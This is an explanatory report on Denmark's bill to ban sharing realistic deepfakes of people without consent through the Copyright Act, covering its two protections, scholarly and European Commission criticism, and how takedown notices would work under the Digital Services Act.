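# Responses to Denmark's deepfake likeness law and its push for EU-wide adoption

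## What Denmark proposed and where the bill stands

A deepfake is an image, sound recording or video made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) so that it falsely appears to show a real person or event. Denmark plans to make it unlawful to share realistic deepfakes of people without their consent. The government wants to do this by amending the Copyright Act, which is unusual because copyright normally protects creative works. It has also urged the rest of the EU to adopt similar rules. The plan rests on a political agreement of June 2025, and the resulting bill reached parliament on 8 October 2026.

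### The agreement of 26 June 2025

Jakob Engel-Schmidt, then culture minister, announced on 24 April 2025 that the government would invite parliament to negotiate a ban on distributing deepfakes, according to Mondaq's *The Danish Copyright Act*. Two months later the three governing parties (the Social Democrats, Venstre and the Moderates) reached a deal with six others: the Denmark Democrats, the Socialist People's Party, the Conservatives, the Red-Green Alliance, the Social Liberals and the Alternative. The government believed the law would be the first of its kind in Europe, according to The Guardian's *Denmark to tackle deepfakes by giving people copyright to their own features* (2025).

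The Danish Ministry of Culture published the parties' reasons in a two-page text, *Værn mod deling af digitale efterligninger af personlige kendetegn* (2025) ("Safeguard against the sharing of digital imitations of personal characteristics"). Anyone can now download an app that produces convincing fakes, and the parties expected that people would soon be unable to tell genuine material from manipulated material. They wrote that fakes attributing false statements to people could, at worst, become a real problem for democracy. They also expected performers to suffer, because copying a singer's voice or an actor's face had become easy. The text has little on the harm to private individuals. The ministry gave that harm more weight in its later explanatory notes, which describe the main purpose as a clear safeguard against the misuse of other people's personal characteristics.

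The parties turned to the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU regulation on how online platforms must handle illegal content, for enforcement. The DSA relies on other EU laws and national law to define what is illegal, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026). Under Article 16, anyone can report content to a hosting service, which must then decide what to do about it. A Dane who finds a fake video of herself on a social network can already send such a report, but she has to explain why the video is illegal, which may require an argument about defamation or privacy. A law against sharing realistic imitations without consent would make that explanation much shorter. The parties intended the new rules mainly for such reports.

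People who share deepfakes would face neither fines nor prison under the new rules, although a victim might be able to claim damages under ordinary Danish law. However, the Danish DSA supervisor and the European Commission can both fine a platform that fails to meet its obligations, for instance by ignoring a report. The Danish Ministry of Culture acknowledged that the rules apply only in Denmark, so a video that a platform has taken down there may remain visible in other countries.

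### The two protections

The ministry turned the agreement into a draft law that summer. The Danish parliament, the Folketing, posted the text and its explanatory notes on its website as *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om ophavsret*. The draft contains one protection for everybody and another for performers.

Section 73a, the general protection, forbids making available to the public a realistic digitally generated imitation of a person's "personal, physical characteristics", such as appearance or voice, without that person's consent. "Making available to the public" is the copyright term for publishing or sharing, so someone who creates a fake video and keeps it on a private computer does not breach the section. Genuine photographs and recordings also fall outside it. The draft's term for these imitations is broader than "deepfake" because it includes those made with any digital technique,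 not only AI.

Section 86a applies the rule to "all natural persons, including foreign nationals", according to *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025), an unofficial English translation from AEPO-ARTIS, a European association of performers' organisations. The protection lasts until 50 years after the year of the person's death, whereas Denmark's criminal provision on defamation generally stops applying 20 years after a death. Section 73a does not cover imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche or criticism of power or society, unless they amount to misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or significant interests.

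Section 65a forbids making available a realistic digitally generated imitation of a performer's artistic performance without the performer's consent. This protection also lasts until 50 years after the year of the performer's death. A fake recording of a well-known singer performing a song she never sang could fall under both sections, because it imitates her voice and her performance. The draft extends the protection to *artister*, a Danish word for entertainers such as acrobats, whose acts need not be performances of a literary or artistic work. It would also give these entertainers the ordinary rights in their performances that actors and musicians already have.

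Section 65a, the special protection for performers, covers only citizens and residents of the European Economic Area (the EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). An American singer living in the United States could not rely on it in Denmark, but could rely on the general protection in section 73a, which does not have this limit.

The remedies differ as well. Under either section, a court could order the removal of an imitation from the medium where it appeared. A performer could also claim compensation under the Copyright Act from anyone who breached section 65a intentionally or negligently. The draft gives no equivalent claim to a person who relies on section 73a alone, who would have to use the ordinary rules on damages. A professional performer would therefore have a firmer claim to money than a private individual, even though the private individual may well have suffered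 more. Under the agreement that the Danish Ministry of Culture published in June 2025, a person who shared an imitation would not face a fine or prison for breaching either section.

### What the law already covers

Criminal law already covers some of the worst cases. Under section 264e of the Danish Criminal Code, anyone who shares material that uses another person's name or picture to improperly manipulate that person's appearance can be fined or imprisoned for up to six months. Lawmakers had deepfakes in mind when they wrote it, as the preparatory notes mention videos in which a person appears to do or say something that never happened. Other provisions punish defamation and the sharing of private images. The Marketing Practices Act prevents businesses from using a person's picture in advertising without permission, and data protection law can apply to an imitation if the person is identifiable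 from it.

Many legal systems group such protections as personality rights, which protect a person's dignity, privacy and identity rather than a creative work. Danish law spreads them over several statutes and some unwritten principles, so a victim has to find a provision that fits and meet its conditions. Under section 264e, for example, the manipulation must be improper, which a court judges case by case with regard to freedom of expression. The victim also normally has to bring the prosecution. Section 73a would instead make it unlawful to share a realistic imitation of someone without their consent, unless the exception for satire and criticism applied.

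The EU's AI Act instead requires transparency. Article 50(4) requires those who use an AI system to produce a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial, and Article 50(2) requires the providers of such systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format. Neither duty depends on the consent of the person depicted. Someone who posted a properly labelled deepfake of a neighbour without the neighbour's consent would satisfy the disclosure rule but could still breach section 73a.

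### Why "copyright in your own face" is misleading

Press reports have often presented the plan as a form of copyright in one's own body, as The Guardian did in its June 2025 headline. More than a year later, World IP Review's *Denmark targets AI deepfakes with landmark personality rights bill* (2026) still described "automatic IP rights" in likeness and voice, although its headline called the proposal a personality rights bill. The comparison to copyright is understandable because the rule would be part of the Copyright Act, use the concept of making available to the public, and last for decades after death, as copyright does.

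The ministry wrote in its explanatory notes, however, that the right to one's own image in Danish law basically serves a different interest from section 2 of the Copyright Act, which protects works against imitation. The Act's rules on photographs, also described in the notes, illustrate the difference. The photographer, not the person pictured, has the exclusive right to copy a photograph and make it available to the public, but needs the customer's consent to use a portrait taken on commission. Section 73a would not change these rules, so the person pictured would gain no control over the real photograph, but she could object if someone animated it and shared a video in which she seemed to speak.

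The penalties also differ. Copyright infringement can lead to a fine or, in aggravated cases, up to 18 months in prison, and the Criminal Code allows up to six years for particularly serious infringements. The drafters excluded section 73a from these penalties by rewriting the Copyright Act's list of punishable breaches, which would otherwise have included the new section automatically. The section also forbids only public sharing, so it would not give people control over every use of their likeness. The Guardian therefore overstated what the draft would do when it reported that the government meant to clamp down on the "creation and dissemination" of deepfakes.

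The protection for performers is closer to copyright. Section 65a directly follows the existing rules on performers' rights, which are among what lawyers call related or neighbouring rights because they resemble copyright but don't require the holder to have created a work. The ministry also attached a long list of copyright provisions to section 65a, including many of the Act's usual exceptions and its rules on transferring rights. It attached no such list to section 73a, whose purpose is closer to that of a personality right.

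### From draft to bill

The Ministry of Culture held a public consultation from 7 July to 21 August 2025, according to *Ministry of Culture closes consultation on Bill amending Copyright Act* by the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. Under the consultation draft, the rules would take effect on 31 March 2026. The draft excluded the Faroe Islands and Greenland, which are largely self-governing parts of the Danish realm, though a royal decree could later extend the rules to Greenland.

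Denmark also had to notify the European Commission under the TRIS procedure, which requires member states to submit certain draft rules to the Commission and the other member states for comment before adopting them. The version Denmark submitted (notification 2025/0654/DK) moved the start date to 1 July 2026. The Commission responded on 3 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission issued opinion on Danish Bill amending Copyright Act*.

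By then the original timetable had become unrealistic. The Danish Prime Minister's Office's *Status for lovforslag mv. 2025/26* (2025), a December 2025 list of the bills that ministers planned to introduce, scheduled the copyright bill for introduction in the first half of March 2026. *Status for lovforslag mv. 2025/26* (2026), dated 3 February, kept the same schedule. A bill introduced in March could hardly have taken effect by the end of that month, but a July start was still possible.

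That date also passed, after a political interruption. Parliament began a new series of bill numbers in the spring. The official record, Folketingstidende's *10. møde* (2026), lists L 1 as introduced on 12 May and L 2 as introduced on 26 May by an acting finance minister. In June a new coalition of the Social Democrats, the Socialist People's Party, the Moderates and the Social Liberals published its programme, *Det politiske grundlag for firkløverregeringen* (2026), and promised to respect existing political agreements. All four parties had signed the deepfake agreement a year earlier, so the change of government did not remove support for it.

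It is unclear whether the previous government introduced the bill in March. If it did, the bill would have lapsed, because unfinished Danish bills do not carry over into a new parliamentary session. The October press coverage mentioned no earlier attempt. Politiken's *Kulturminister vil forbyde deling af deepfakes* (2026) called the bill new, and Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) traced it to the June 2025 agreement.

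Zenia Stampe, a minister from the Social Liberals, introduced the bill on 8 October 2026. She told reporters that someone had turned a picture from her profile into a video in which she appeared to speak, and that she found this deeply intrusive even though the video might have carried a satire label. She also mentioned Karsten Hønge, a politician from the Socialist People's Party, whose likeness had appeared in hundreds of false posts about Greenland. Her emphasis matched that of the 2025 agreement. She said in a statement quoted in The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026) that one of the main goals was to "get the tech giants to take down manipulated content quickly".

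The October bill broadly matches the consultation draft. Politiken reported that it protects all citizens and gives artists' performances additional protection. Euronews reported that it exempts satire, parody and political or social criticism, but not seriously dangerous misinformation. The section numbers and detailed terms above come from the 2025 draft, and the ministry may have changed some of them before October.

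Stampe hopes the law can take effect on 1 January 2027, which would be its third planned start date. When she introduced the bill, it still needed parliament's approval, so web pages from earlier in 2026 that describe the law as adopted or in force are wrong.

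## Whether copyright law is the right instrument

Most of the legal scholars who reviewed the draft sympathised with its aim but doubted that it belonged in the Copyright Act. The copyright professor Bernt Hugenholtz set out the main objection in August 2025, in Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Deepfake Bills in Denmark and the Netherlands*. He argued that copyright gives authors a right they can sell so that their works spread and earn them money. Someone who finds a fake video of herself usually wants it to disappear. Hugenholtz thought that a law on the copyright model would present deepfakes as "a new licensing opportunity". He preferred to use privacy law for damage to a person's reputation, and media or election law for damage to public trust.

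In *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del, Spørgsmål 26* (2025), the Danish parliament's culture committee asked the minister to respond to Hugenholtz. It also asked why a law meant to stop people sharing imitations should sit in a statute that traditionally supports the sharing of creative work.

### The case for a personality right

Several critics wanted Denmark to use a personality right instead of copyright. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, recommended a general personality right in its reply to the ministry's consultation. The intellectual property lawyer Luca Schirru also argued that deepfakes belong under personality rights, according to Tech Policy Press' *Denmark Leads EU Push to Copyright Faces in Fight Against Deepfakes*.

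Whether the law treats likeness as a personality right or as intellectual property affects what people can do with the right. In most of continental Europe, people use personality rights mainly to stop others from doing something, and cannot transfer them. The owner of an intellectual property right can usually sell or license it. A young actor might therefore sign away control of her digital likeness in her first contract and regret it later. Portante D'Alessandro (2026) warned in *Modern problems (do not) require modern solutions* of exploitative deals like those already common in the music industry.

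This objection applies only partly to the Danish draft, since the Copyright Act's transfer rules would cover the performers' right in section 65a but not the general protection in section 73a. People could charge for their consent under section 73a, but they can already do that. Danish courts recognise a right of publicity, Portante D'Alessandro explains, which allows anyone, famous or not, to license the commercial use of their identity. The objection is stronger for performers, but even Hugenholtz accepted that they should have a right to control digital replicas of their performances.

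Alma Eggers saw some merit in a commercial right. In Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026), she argued that a photograph records a real moment in someone's life, whereas a deepfake creates an avatar. A person's digital appearance is therefore easier to separate from the person than a photograph was, and companies already pay for it. Personality rights can stop an unauthorised use, but courts have no established way to price it, which makes damages hard to assess. This point gives little support to section 73a, because claims under it would follow the ordinary rules on damages. Eggers favoured an intellectual property right for performers, provided it came with strong moral rights, which protect an author's personal bond with a work, for example by allowing the author to object to a distorted version. She thought personality rights remained indispensable for pornographic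 deepfakes.

Existing copyright law also does little for the person in a deepfake. Portante D’Alessandro points out that the photographer has rights in the source picture, and that the maker of the deepfake may own copyright in the result if they made enough creative choices. In principle this holds even for pornography made without consent. The person depicted usually owns the rights to neither. Portante D’Alessandro would prefer to deny copyright to deepfakes made without consent, so that their makers could profit less from them, though she accepts that this alone would not stop people from making and sharing them.

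### The Danish reply

*Deepfakes* (Mathiasen, Stilhoff and Bay, 2025), a guest post on the intellectual property blog IPKat by three lawyers at the Danish firm Gorrissen Federspiel, responded to the criticism. The lawyers agreed that the subject belongs to personality rights, but wrote that placing the protection in the Copyright Act "does not turn it into an actual copyright". They thought the ministry chose that Act mainly because the new protection touches interests that already matter in copyright law. *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes* (Karttunen, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, reported that the ministry's explanatory notes make the same concession.

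The lawyers' main argument was about legal certainty. Danish courts developed much of the protection for a person's image case by case, which has at times left its scope, duration and enforcement unclear. Portante D'Alessandro describes a dispute over an online fantasy handball game that used rough sketches of real players together with their names. The court found the sketches too vague to identify anyone, though more distinctive features would have changed that. It allowed the names because the game needed them to work. A player could hardly have predicted either finding from a statute.

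Section 73a would settle some of these questions but leave others open. Its fixed term of protection would extend beyond death, for instance, whereas the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers only living people. Portante D'Alessandro doubts that the draft resolves how to treat invented faces that blend minor features of several people, or highly stylised pictures. She concludes that the amendments are largely redundant.

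Hugenholtz reached a similar conclusion about the law in continental Europe generally. He cited a 2022 study for the Dutch Ministry of Justice, which found that Dutch law already contained sufficient rights and sanctions against deepfakes and that the problem was enforcement. Dirk Visser, whose academic work inspired the Dutch proposal, disagrees. Universiteit Leiden's *Copyright over your own face and voice* (2025) reports that he called current legislation, including the GDPR, inadequate.

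The two camps are partly answering different questions. Even a victim with a good claim in court could cite a short written rule when reporting a video to a platform, so the redundancy argument only partly rebuts the ministry's argument. But Denmark could put the same rule in another statute, so legal certainty is a reason to write the protection down and has little bearing on whether it should go in the Copyright Act.

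One experiment suggests that the copyright label itself might help get images removed. Portante D'Alessandro cites a 2024 study in which researchers posted AI-generated nude images on X. They reported 25 of them under the US copyright takedown law and an identical set of 25 under X's own policy on non-consensual nudity. X removed all the images in the copyright group within 25 hours but none of the others in more than three weeks.

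The result may not apply to Denmark. In the United States, a copyright owner can claim up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement without proving a loss, which may explain why X acted so quickly. EU law provides no such fixed damages, and under the DSA a platform can become liable for any illegal content it knows about, whichever law makes it illegal. Portante D’Alessandro therefore expects a smaller gap in the EU. The researchers also compared copyright with a platform's own rules, whereas Denmark is choosing between two kinds of law. If a personality right made the same video illegal, a platform would have the same duty under the DSA to act on a report.

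### What performers wanted

Section 65a met less resistance. At a conference that opened Denmark's EU presidency in 2025, Sara Indrio, speaking for Danish artists, complained that the law had fallen behind technology, according to Artisten's *AI has shed light on a loophole in the law for performers*. She welcomed the politicians' agreement to fix this.

The gap she described comes from how performers' rights work. A singer can object when someone copies a recording of her concert. But if someone uses an AI system to produce a new song in her voice, the existing right may not apply, because the song may not copy any particular recording. Mathiasen and colleagues give the example of David Bateson, who voices the main character in the computer game *Hitman*. More than 7,500 people used a clone of his voice before the Danish Rights Alliance had it taken offline.

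Section 65a would only partly solve Bateson's problem. He could object to published clips that imitate his performances, but the draft does not cover the AI services that people use to make them. A company that offered customers a voice clone might therefore not breach the rule, though each customer who published a clip could.

COMMUNIA accepted that a related right might suit performers but strongly opposed extending it to entertainers, such as acrobats, who do not perform a literary or artistic work. It argued that a new exclusive right in such acts would unduly restrict the public domain, which anyone may use freely. This concern is reasonable if the right comes to cover a trick or a routine, but weaker if courts limit it to realistic digital copies of a particular entertainer's performance, since another acrobat could still perform the same somersault. The draft is vague about what counts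 as an "imitation", so it is hard to know how much the right would cover.

### The Commission's comments

Denmark notified the draft to the European Commission on 31 October 2025 (Kulturministeriet, *Act amending the Copyright Act*, 2025). Digital Policy Alert calls the Commission's reply of 3 February 2026 an opinion, but the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026) describes it as comments, and the difference has legal consequences. Under the directive that governs the procedure, a member state must take comments into account as far as possible but can still adopt its law. The European Parliament's research service published Karttunen's briefing in January, before the Commission replied, and the briefing does not represent either institution's official position.

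COMMUNIA's *European Commission echoes concerns about Danish copyright proposal on deepfakes* gives the most detailed public account of the Commission's comments. COMMUNIA had raised several of the same objections and was pleased to see them repeated, but it quotes the Commission directly on a number of points.

The Commission objected that protecting personal features does not fit the purpose of copyright and related rights, which is to support creative work. It invited Denmark to consider protecting them through "other instruments, other than copyright legislation". COMMUNIA went further and recommended a general personality right.

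The ministry's reply that section 73a is not really copyright resolves only part of the difficulty, because the section borrows the concept of "making available to the public", which EU law developed for works and other protected material such as recordings. The Commission expected serious inconsistencies if courts applied that concept to a face or a voice. If a pupil sent a fake video of a classmate to a closed group of 20 people, for example, a Danish court would have to decide whether the group was a "public", using judgments about matters such as television in hotel rooms. A different statute would not necessarily solve this. Portante D'Alessandro finds a similar uncertainty in the EU directive on violence against women, which may not cover sexual deepfakes shared in private messages or small groups.

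For performers, the draft refers to an imitation that people are likely to confuse with an actual reproduction of a performance. The Commission pointed out that the draft does not define such an imitation or explain how it relates to the established concepts of "fixation" (a recording) and "reproduction" (a copy). The Danish authorities had argued that a digital imitation is "a manipulated reproduction" of a performance, and that a reproduction need not involve a recording.

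EU law already harmonises performers' rights over copies of their recorded performances. If an imitation counts as a copy, Denmark is altering a right that EU law has already defined; otherwise, it is creating a new right and needs to say what that right covers. A generated song that the imitated singer never sang is a hard case for the Danish argument, because it is unclear which performance the song reproduces. The Commission reminded Denmark to preserve a fair balance between the new right and other fundamental rights.

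COMMUNIA reports that Denmark's section 65a protects performers until 50 years after their death, while the EU's Copyright Term Directive limits protection to 50 years after the performance. It also reports that the Commission asked Denmark to review the period. If a singer performs in 2030 and dies in 2090, protection would end in 2080 under the limit COMMUNIA describes and in 2140 under the Danish rule.

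Denmark might answer that the directive does not apply to a new kind of right. That answer would be hard to reconcile with its claim that an imitation is a reproduction, because the claim ties the new right to the performances that the directive covers. The Commission's objection on this point concerned performers, so it does not show that the equally long protection in section 73a breaches the directive.

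**Filtering under Article 17.** Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes large content-sharing platforms liable for infringing uploads. To avoid liability for unlicensed material, they must make best efforts to block works that rights holders have identified to them. In practice this often means comparing each upload with a file from the rights holder. The Danish draft linked the performers' protection to this system. According to COMMUNIA, the Commission objected that platforms would in effect have to filter for realistic imitations of performances, which it considered an undue widening of Article 17 that could disrupt the EU's internal market.

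Such filtering would also be technically harder. A platform can compare an uploaded song with the original recording, but a newly generated song has no original. The filter would have to recognise the singer's voice and then tell an unauthorised clone from the singer herself, a human impersonator and an authorised imitation. Mistakes would block lawful uploads, including some by the performers the rule is meant to protect. Private individuals would not gain from the filtering, since the Commission's objection concerned imitations of performances.

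### A labelled deepfake of a politician

The Commission's remaining concern was how the draft would work alongside the AI Act's disclosure rule for deepfakes, Article 50(4). For example, a campaign group might publish a realistic video in which a Danish party leader appears to promise a cut in pensions, without her consent but with the words "AI-generated" displayed throughout.

The label satisfies the AI Act, but whether the video breaches section 73a depends on the word "realistic". Mathiasen and colleagues explain that an imitation is realistic if people are likely to confuse it with the person. The campaign group could argue that nobody who reads the label would be confused. If a court agreed, the party leader would lose the new protection because the group had followed the EU's labelling rule, and would have to rely on older law, such as defamation. COMMUNIA reports that the Commission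 considered this outcome inconsistent with the purpose of the Danish proposal.

The result would be odd in other ways too. The AI Act's disclosure duty does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal activities. A hobbyist who shared the same video without a label might therefore breach section 73a, while the campaign group would not. If another user cropped out the label and reposted the video, the copy could be unlawful even though the original was lawful.

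The problem arises because the draft aims both to prevent the public from being misled and to let people decide whether others may use their face and voice. A clear label does much to achieve the first aim but nothing to achieve the second. Visser pointed out that a filmmaker who used a deepfake of a famous actor and disclosed it at the end of the film would still have used the actor's image and voice without permission. A test based on confusion is therefore much better suited to preventing deception than to protecting consent.

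According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission proposed that an AI Act label should not affect whether an imitation resembles someone, falsely appears genuine or is likely to cause confusion. A court would then judge the party leader's face and voice in the video as if the label were absent. The AI Act itself only makes sense if read in a similar way. Article 3(60) defines a deepfake as content that would falsely appear authentic, so if a label removed that appearance, labelled content would no longer be a deepfake and would no longer need its label.

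The conflict was still theoretical when the Commission wrote, because under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, Article 50 would not apply until 2 August 2026. On that timetable, its disclosure duty would already be in force if the Danish law took effect on 1 January 2027.

### What the October bill changed

B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reported that the October 2026 bill kept both protections, so the government did not drop the performers' right in response to the Commission. World IP Review referred to intellectual property rights, which suggests the government also declined the invitation to look outside copyright law.

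It is unclear whether the ministry defined "imitation", shortened the performers' term, removed the link to Article 17 or told courts to disregard labels. It could have made any of these changes without abandoning its basic plan. For labels, a sentence in the bill or its explanatory notes would have been enough. But the government would have to move section 73a into another statute to meet the objection about intellectual property.

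## Removing a deepfake from a foreign platform

Zenia Stampe's experience can help test whether the bill would get fake videos off social media quickly. Someone made a video from her profile picture, and according to B.T., she told reporters that it might have said "satire" at the end or appeared on a satire page. Suppose the law is in force, the video is on a large American platform, and she wants it removed.

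### Writing the notice

Under Article 16 of the DSA, Stampe would have to give the exact web address of the video, her name and email address, and a statement that she believes in good faith that her report is accurate and complete. She would also have to give a precise and "sufficiently substantiated" explanation of why the video is illegal, as Karttunen writes.

The explanation matters because a hosting service is not liable for illegal content it does not know about. A notice removes that protection only if a diligent company could recognise the content as illegal without a detailed legal examination. If Stampe relied on section 264e of the Criminal Code, a moderator would have to decide whether the manipulation was "improper", and the platform could plausibly argue that this was not obvious.

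Under section 73a, she would need to show that the video was a realistic digital imitation of her and that the public could see it, and state that she had not consented. She would not have to show that anyone meant harm, because the section also covers negligent and unintentional sharing, according to the Danish Ministry of Culture's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* (2025), the English text of the version sent to Brussels. In court, the person who shared the video would have to prove that she had consented.

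A moderator could judge realism mostly by watching the video. The ministry's notes suggest that viewers would be unlikely to mistake a figure with neon green skin and pink eyes for the real person, but that subtle elf ears might not prevent confusion.

Stampe told reporters that she had taken the picture herself, so she probably owns the photographer's right in it and could already report the video for using her photograph. Most victims lack this claim. Someone whose face came from a colleague's holiday picture, or whose voice came from a podcast, would usually not have it, so Section 73a would do more for them than for Stampe.

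Thomas Heldrup of the Danish Rights Alliance, which sends such reports, told Tech Policy Press that the main obstacle had been that platforms such as Meta and TikTok did not recognise personality rights as a basis for removal. He expected a right in the Copyright Act to give his organisation the best conditions for enforcement. Denmark has never had a clear personality right in another statute, so his experience does not show that platforms would refuse a notice based on one. According to Karttunen, the Danish Media Council for Children and Young People also thought the amendments could improve victims' chances of getting material taken down.

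### What the platform must do

The platform must confirm that it has received the notice, decide on it in a timely and objective way, and tell Stampe the result and how she can challenge it. The DSA sets no deadline in hours or days. Ask Hesby Holm, who runs the Danish organisation Digital Accountability, told Tech Policy Press that the obligations were "very opaque". Denmark has little room to add its own deadline, because the DSA is meant to harmonise these duties across the EU.

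The DSA does not oblige platforms to remove everything users report. If a platform leaves an illegal video online after a sufficiently clear notice, national law determines the consequences. The remedies under section 73a are modest, so most of the pressure on the platform would have to come from the authorities that enforce the DSA.

Those authorities can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. But the Danish authority could seldom fine a large foreign platform. If a platform has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, the Commission shares responsibility for it with the authority in the country where the company has its main EU establishment. For Meta, TikTok, Google and X, that country is Ireland. Stampe could complain to the Danish authority, which would normally pass her complaint to the Irish one.

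The authorities can fine a platform for ignoring notices or handling them carelessly, but not merely for disagreeing about one video. They would have a much weaker case against a platform that considered her notice properly but wrongly concluded that the video was satire.

### Companies outside Denmark and the EU

The DSA would apply to the platform even though it is American-owned, because the act covers services offered to people in the EU wherever the company is based. A company with no establishment in the EU must appoint a legal representative there, and if it doesn't, any member state may take action against it. Collecting a fine would be much harder if the company had no staff or assets in Europe.

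The large platforms have European offices, but this raises a different legal difficulty because it brings them under the country-of-origin rule in the EU's e-commerce directive. Under this rule, an online service is generally subject to the law of the member state where it is established, and other member states can impose stricter requirements only in limited circumstances. The directive exempts copyright and neighbouring rights from the rule, but not personality rights. In *eDate Advertising* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice applied the rule to claims that online publications had infringed people's personality rights.

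A platform established in Ireland might therefore argue that Denmark could not hold it to a stricter standard than Irish law does. This could affect Stampe's notice, because under the DSA, content that breaches a national law counts as illegal only if that law complies with EU law.

Placing section 73a in the Copyright Act might help Denmark claim the exemption. However, the ministry proposed renaming the statute the "Copyright etc. Act" because it would now contain rights that are not copyright, including a personality right. That explanation addresses the objection to "copyright in your own face", but it weakens Denmark's claim to the exemption. Denmark has a stronger claim for section 65a, the performers' right, because it resembles existing neighbouring rights. Denmark could also rely on the directive's exception for protecting human dignity, but it would generally have to justify each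 measure and first ask Ireland to act.

Small foreign sites pose a more practical problem because their operators may ignore notices. MrDeepFakes, a website for pornographic deepfakes, had 12 million monthly users in November 2023. It closed in May 2025, and its operators blamed a "critical service provider" that had stopped working with them. Journalists from several countries, including Denmark, had been investigating who ran it. The DSA's notice procedure also covers companies that host websites, so if a site ignores a victim, the victim can report the content to its hosting company. This works only if that company serves the EU and cares about the consequences of ignoring the report.

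### What stays visible abroad

The Danish Ministry of Culture acknowledged in 2025 that even a successful notice might remove the video only in Denmark. Karttunen explains that large platforms would comply through geo-blocking, which hides content from users who appear to be in a particular country. MrDeepFakes' operators blocked British visitors this way in April 2024, after the UK proposed a law against making such material, but the site remained available elsewhere for another year.

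Geo-blocking would solve most of the problem for Stampe, because nearly everyone who recognises a Danish culture minister lives in Denmark. Some people there could still get around the block with a virtual private network. A Danish student at a German university would gain much less, because her classmates could still watch a fake video of her. She would have to rely on German law or the platform's own rules, which may lead to removal worldwide.

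Stampe's other example is the false posts about Greenland that used Karsten Hønge's likeness. The 2025 draft excluded Greenland, although it is part of the Danish realm, so the posts could disappear in Denmark but remain visible in Greenland, where they might do more political damage.

### What the X cases suggest about enforcement

The Commission's dealings with X offer some evidence of how much pressure a platform would face. In late 2025 and early 2026, many X users had the company's chatbot, Grok, alter photographs of real people to make them appear undressed. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate that users generated and spread at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children.

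The Commission opened an investigation, but on 3 December 2026 Vergnolle still described its outcome as undecided. Very large platforms must assess the risks their services create, yet she found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk, and that X had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as "low risk". She asks what people can expect for more contested content if the Commission cannot enforce the rules where the illegality is clearest. Her question applies to a possibly satirical video of a minister, which is far more contested.

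Her argument applies only indirectly to Stampe's notice, because the part of the DSA she examines concerns how a platform handles risk overall. A company could neglect that duty and still answer individual reports properly. The Danish experts interviewed by Tech Policy Press provide more direct evidence. They all said that requests to platforms such as Instagram and TikTok rarely work, although they were describing their experience and not a systematic count.

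An older case against X shows that the Commission is willing to impose fines. In late 2025, after a two-year investigation, it fined the company €120 million, partly because it considered X's blue checkmarks deceptive. This was the first penalty under the DSA (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the rules (MediaPost, 2026, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*). X is still asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and the US Justice Department applied in September to support X's case.

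The threat of a fine may make platforms build better systems for handling notices, but fines come much too slowly to help someone whose fake video is spreading today.

### Whether the video would count as satire

The person who posted the video could respond that it was satire. Section 73a(2) would exempt the video if it was "mainly" satire or criticism and was not seriously dangerous misinformation.

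The ministry's notes give Stampe some support. They say both the picture and the soundtrack should make the joke clear, because people often watch videos without sound or listen without looking. A caption at the end would miss viewers who stop watching early, and the context a satire page provides is lost when someone shares the video elsewhere.

Even so, a misleading joke would not automatically lose the exemption. The notes give examples of serious danger, such as a fake police chief encouraging vigilante justice or a fake celebrity urging people to make particular financial transactions. Damage to reputation would have to be especially significant, for instance if the person might lose her job or appear to be involved in a crime. The notes add that politicians must tolerate more criticism than private individuals, in line with European Court of Human Rights case law.

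The video would probably be lawful if the fake Stampe made a foolish remark about museum tickets, but probably not if she appeared to admit taking bribes, unless the joke was obvious. Stampe's more basic objection, that the manipulation itself was intrusive, would probably not stop the exemption from applying, so the video she used to promote her bill might remain online.

It is less clear whether serious political criticism is exempt. A campaign group might publish a sober video in which a minister appears to admit that a climate target is unreachable. The wording of section 73a(2) seems to cover this as political criticism, but the notes describe all the exempt categories, including criticism of power, as clear expressions of humour, entertainment or ridicule, which suggests that a serious video would not qualify.

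A video that imitated an artist's performance would also have to satisfy the separate exception attached to section 65a, which covers parody, caricature and pastiche. A court must check that the use does not unreasonably damage the artist's legitimate interests.

### Complaints about the wording

The media's main complaint was that the satire exception is too hard to apply. Danske Medier, the trade association for Danish media companies, replied to the ministry's consultation in *Høringssvar vedr. udkast til lov om ændring af lov om ophavsret* (2025). It accepted the draft's aims and welcomed the attempt to protect satire, but objected to the words "mainly" and "specifically cause serious danger", which it thought would be very difficult to judge in practice. It also wanted the notes to refer clearly to the media's extended freedom of expression, and worried that its members might have to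 pay more to organisations that collect money for rights holders.

The ministry kept the disputed wording in the version it sent to the Commission, but added a provision on news that was not in the consultation draft published by Folketinget. A news programme could show an imitation that was already public if this was necessary to inform viewers about current events. For example, it could show part of the Stampe video in a report on political deepfakes, but could not use the clip merely as decoration. The provision addresses part of the media's concern but does not resolve the uncertainty for satirists.

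Justitia, a Danish think tank, feared that the limit on the satire exception would create uncertainty about satire and criticism of power, particularly because Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation". Katrine Daugaard of Liberal Alliance, a party outside the June 2025 agreement, put this concern to the minister in the Folketing's *KUU alm. del Spørgsmål 29*, a written question from October 2025. She also asked whether the government had documented any cases in which deepfakes had threatened Danish democracy.

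The notified draft's notes define misinformation as untrue, misleading or erroneous information that could lead to harm, including harm to someone's reputation. Most satire attributes invented words to someone, and much of it aims to damage a reputation. The definition therefore does little to separate lawful satire from unlawful satire, and the distinction depends almost entirely on whether the danger is "serious".

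The ministry also consulted Facebook, Instagram, Google, TikTok and LinkedIn, but not X, as well as trade bodies such as Danish Industry and the IT Industry Association. It is unclear whether any of the platforms replied, although their moderators would be the first to apply the wording that Danske Medier found difficult.

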